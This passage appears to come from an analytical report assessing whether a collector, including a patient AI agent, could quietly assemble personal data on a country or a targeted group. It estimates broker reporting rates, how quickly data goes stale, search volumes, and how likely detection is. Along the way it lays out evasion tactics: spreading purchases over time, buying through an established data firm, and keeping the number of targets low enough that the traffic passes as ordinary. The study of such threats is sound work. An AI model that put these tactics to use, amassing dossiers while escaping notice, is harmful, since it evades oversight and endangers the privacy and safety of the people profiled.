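There is hardly any evidence on how often brokers report would-be buyers to an authority. Sherman and colleagues list how each of the 12 brokers they contacted responded, and none of the listed responses was such a report. Five of the 12 had no verification process beyond a form for payment details, and one of the three that sold data had told Vermont's official register that it had no process for vetting buyers. But 12 approaches are too few to establish the rate. If brokers reported 2 per cent of approaches, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no reports among 12. Even if they reported 20 per cent, the chance would be about 7 per cent.

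The number of sellers depends more on how many kinds of data the collector wants than on how many people it profiles. A few big brokers cover most adults, so the national project might use the same 50 companies as the project covering 100,000 people, but place far larger orders. Repeat purchases add less risk than the formula implies, because a seller that accepted the first order will probably accept the tenth.

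One report rarely starts an investigation. If each of 50 sellers has a 2 per cent chance of filing a report, the chance of two or more reports is 26 per cent, and of three or more, 8 per cent. Investigators can connect reports that reach the same office and share a detail, such as a company name, a director or a bank account. They do this fastest when there are victims, because they can trace many losses back to one source.

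Reports stay isolated when each describes something small and apparently lawful. A broker that turns away an odd customer has not witnessed a crime, and no American agency is responsible for collecting reports of such refusals. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but they file millions of reports a year. Sellers may also ignore explicit warnings, as the FTC accused the data broker ChoicePoint of doing.

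If an investigation did start, investigators could use the sellers' records. One broker's site displayed the Duke team's location and internet address every time they visited, and another broker recorded a video call without their consent. Invoices, contracts and payment records would also survive. These records are much more useful for explaining a purchase afterwards than for preventing it.

### Patience against scale

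A patient system would have several advantages in avoiding notice. Businesses buy marketing lists every day, and a seller can't tell from a routine order that the buyer plans to combine the list with 49 others. A system that only stores the data creates no fraud victims. An AI agent does not get bored or greedy, and does not need to sell the data to cover living expenses. Large operations have also escaped notice before. The OPM theft went undiscovered for about a year, and researchers never learned who had assembled the four billion Chinese records.

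But collecting slowly conflicts with the limits on how old the data can be. If a collector spread its purchases evenly over two years, the average entry would be a year old at the end, and about 12 per cent of addresses and 20 per cent of employers would be wrong. Waiting has little effect on the accuracy of birth dates, parents' names or records of chronic illness, but it makes the classes of data that must be no more than a month old too stale to use. To keep those classes current, a collector needs continuing access to many sources, so it risks discovery every month. If that risk were 5 per cent a month, the collector would have a 54 per cent chance of going undiscovered for one year and a 16 per cent chance of going undiscovered for three.

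Collecting data on this scale would leave evidence. A company with no known customers that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on personal data would attract questions from its bank and the brokers' lawyers, and perhaps from journalists and rival buyers. If the collector stole the data instead, each new victim would have its own security staff who could notice the theft, and investigators compare what they find. In one case, a careless deletion made an intrusion obvious to the owner of a bicycle shop.

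The searches would be hard to hide too. If each takes ten minutes, 270 million searches would take 45 million hours, or about 62,500 agents running day and night for a month. If each search opened 20 web pages, the agents would request 180 million pages a day, many of them from the same registers and people-search sites. The sites' operators would notice the load even if they couldn't explain it, and a commercial AI provider would see the searches. For 100,000 people, 23 agents could finish in a month by requesting about 67,000 pages a day, which the operators of a busy website might mistake for ordinary traffic.

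The argument that scale would get a collector noticed is therefore much stronger for a whole country than for a group. Its weakness is that advertising and identity companies already license files on most American adults and query them constantly without causing alarm. A collector that controlled an established firm like these could buy national data without looking unusual, though the firm's employees, auditors and business partners might wonder where the data went. An order of that size from a newly formed shell company would look unusual.

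This argument hardly applies to a single target, because one report and a few searches look like they could come from a landlord or a curious relative. The risk of being noticed comes from breaking into the person's accounts.
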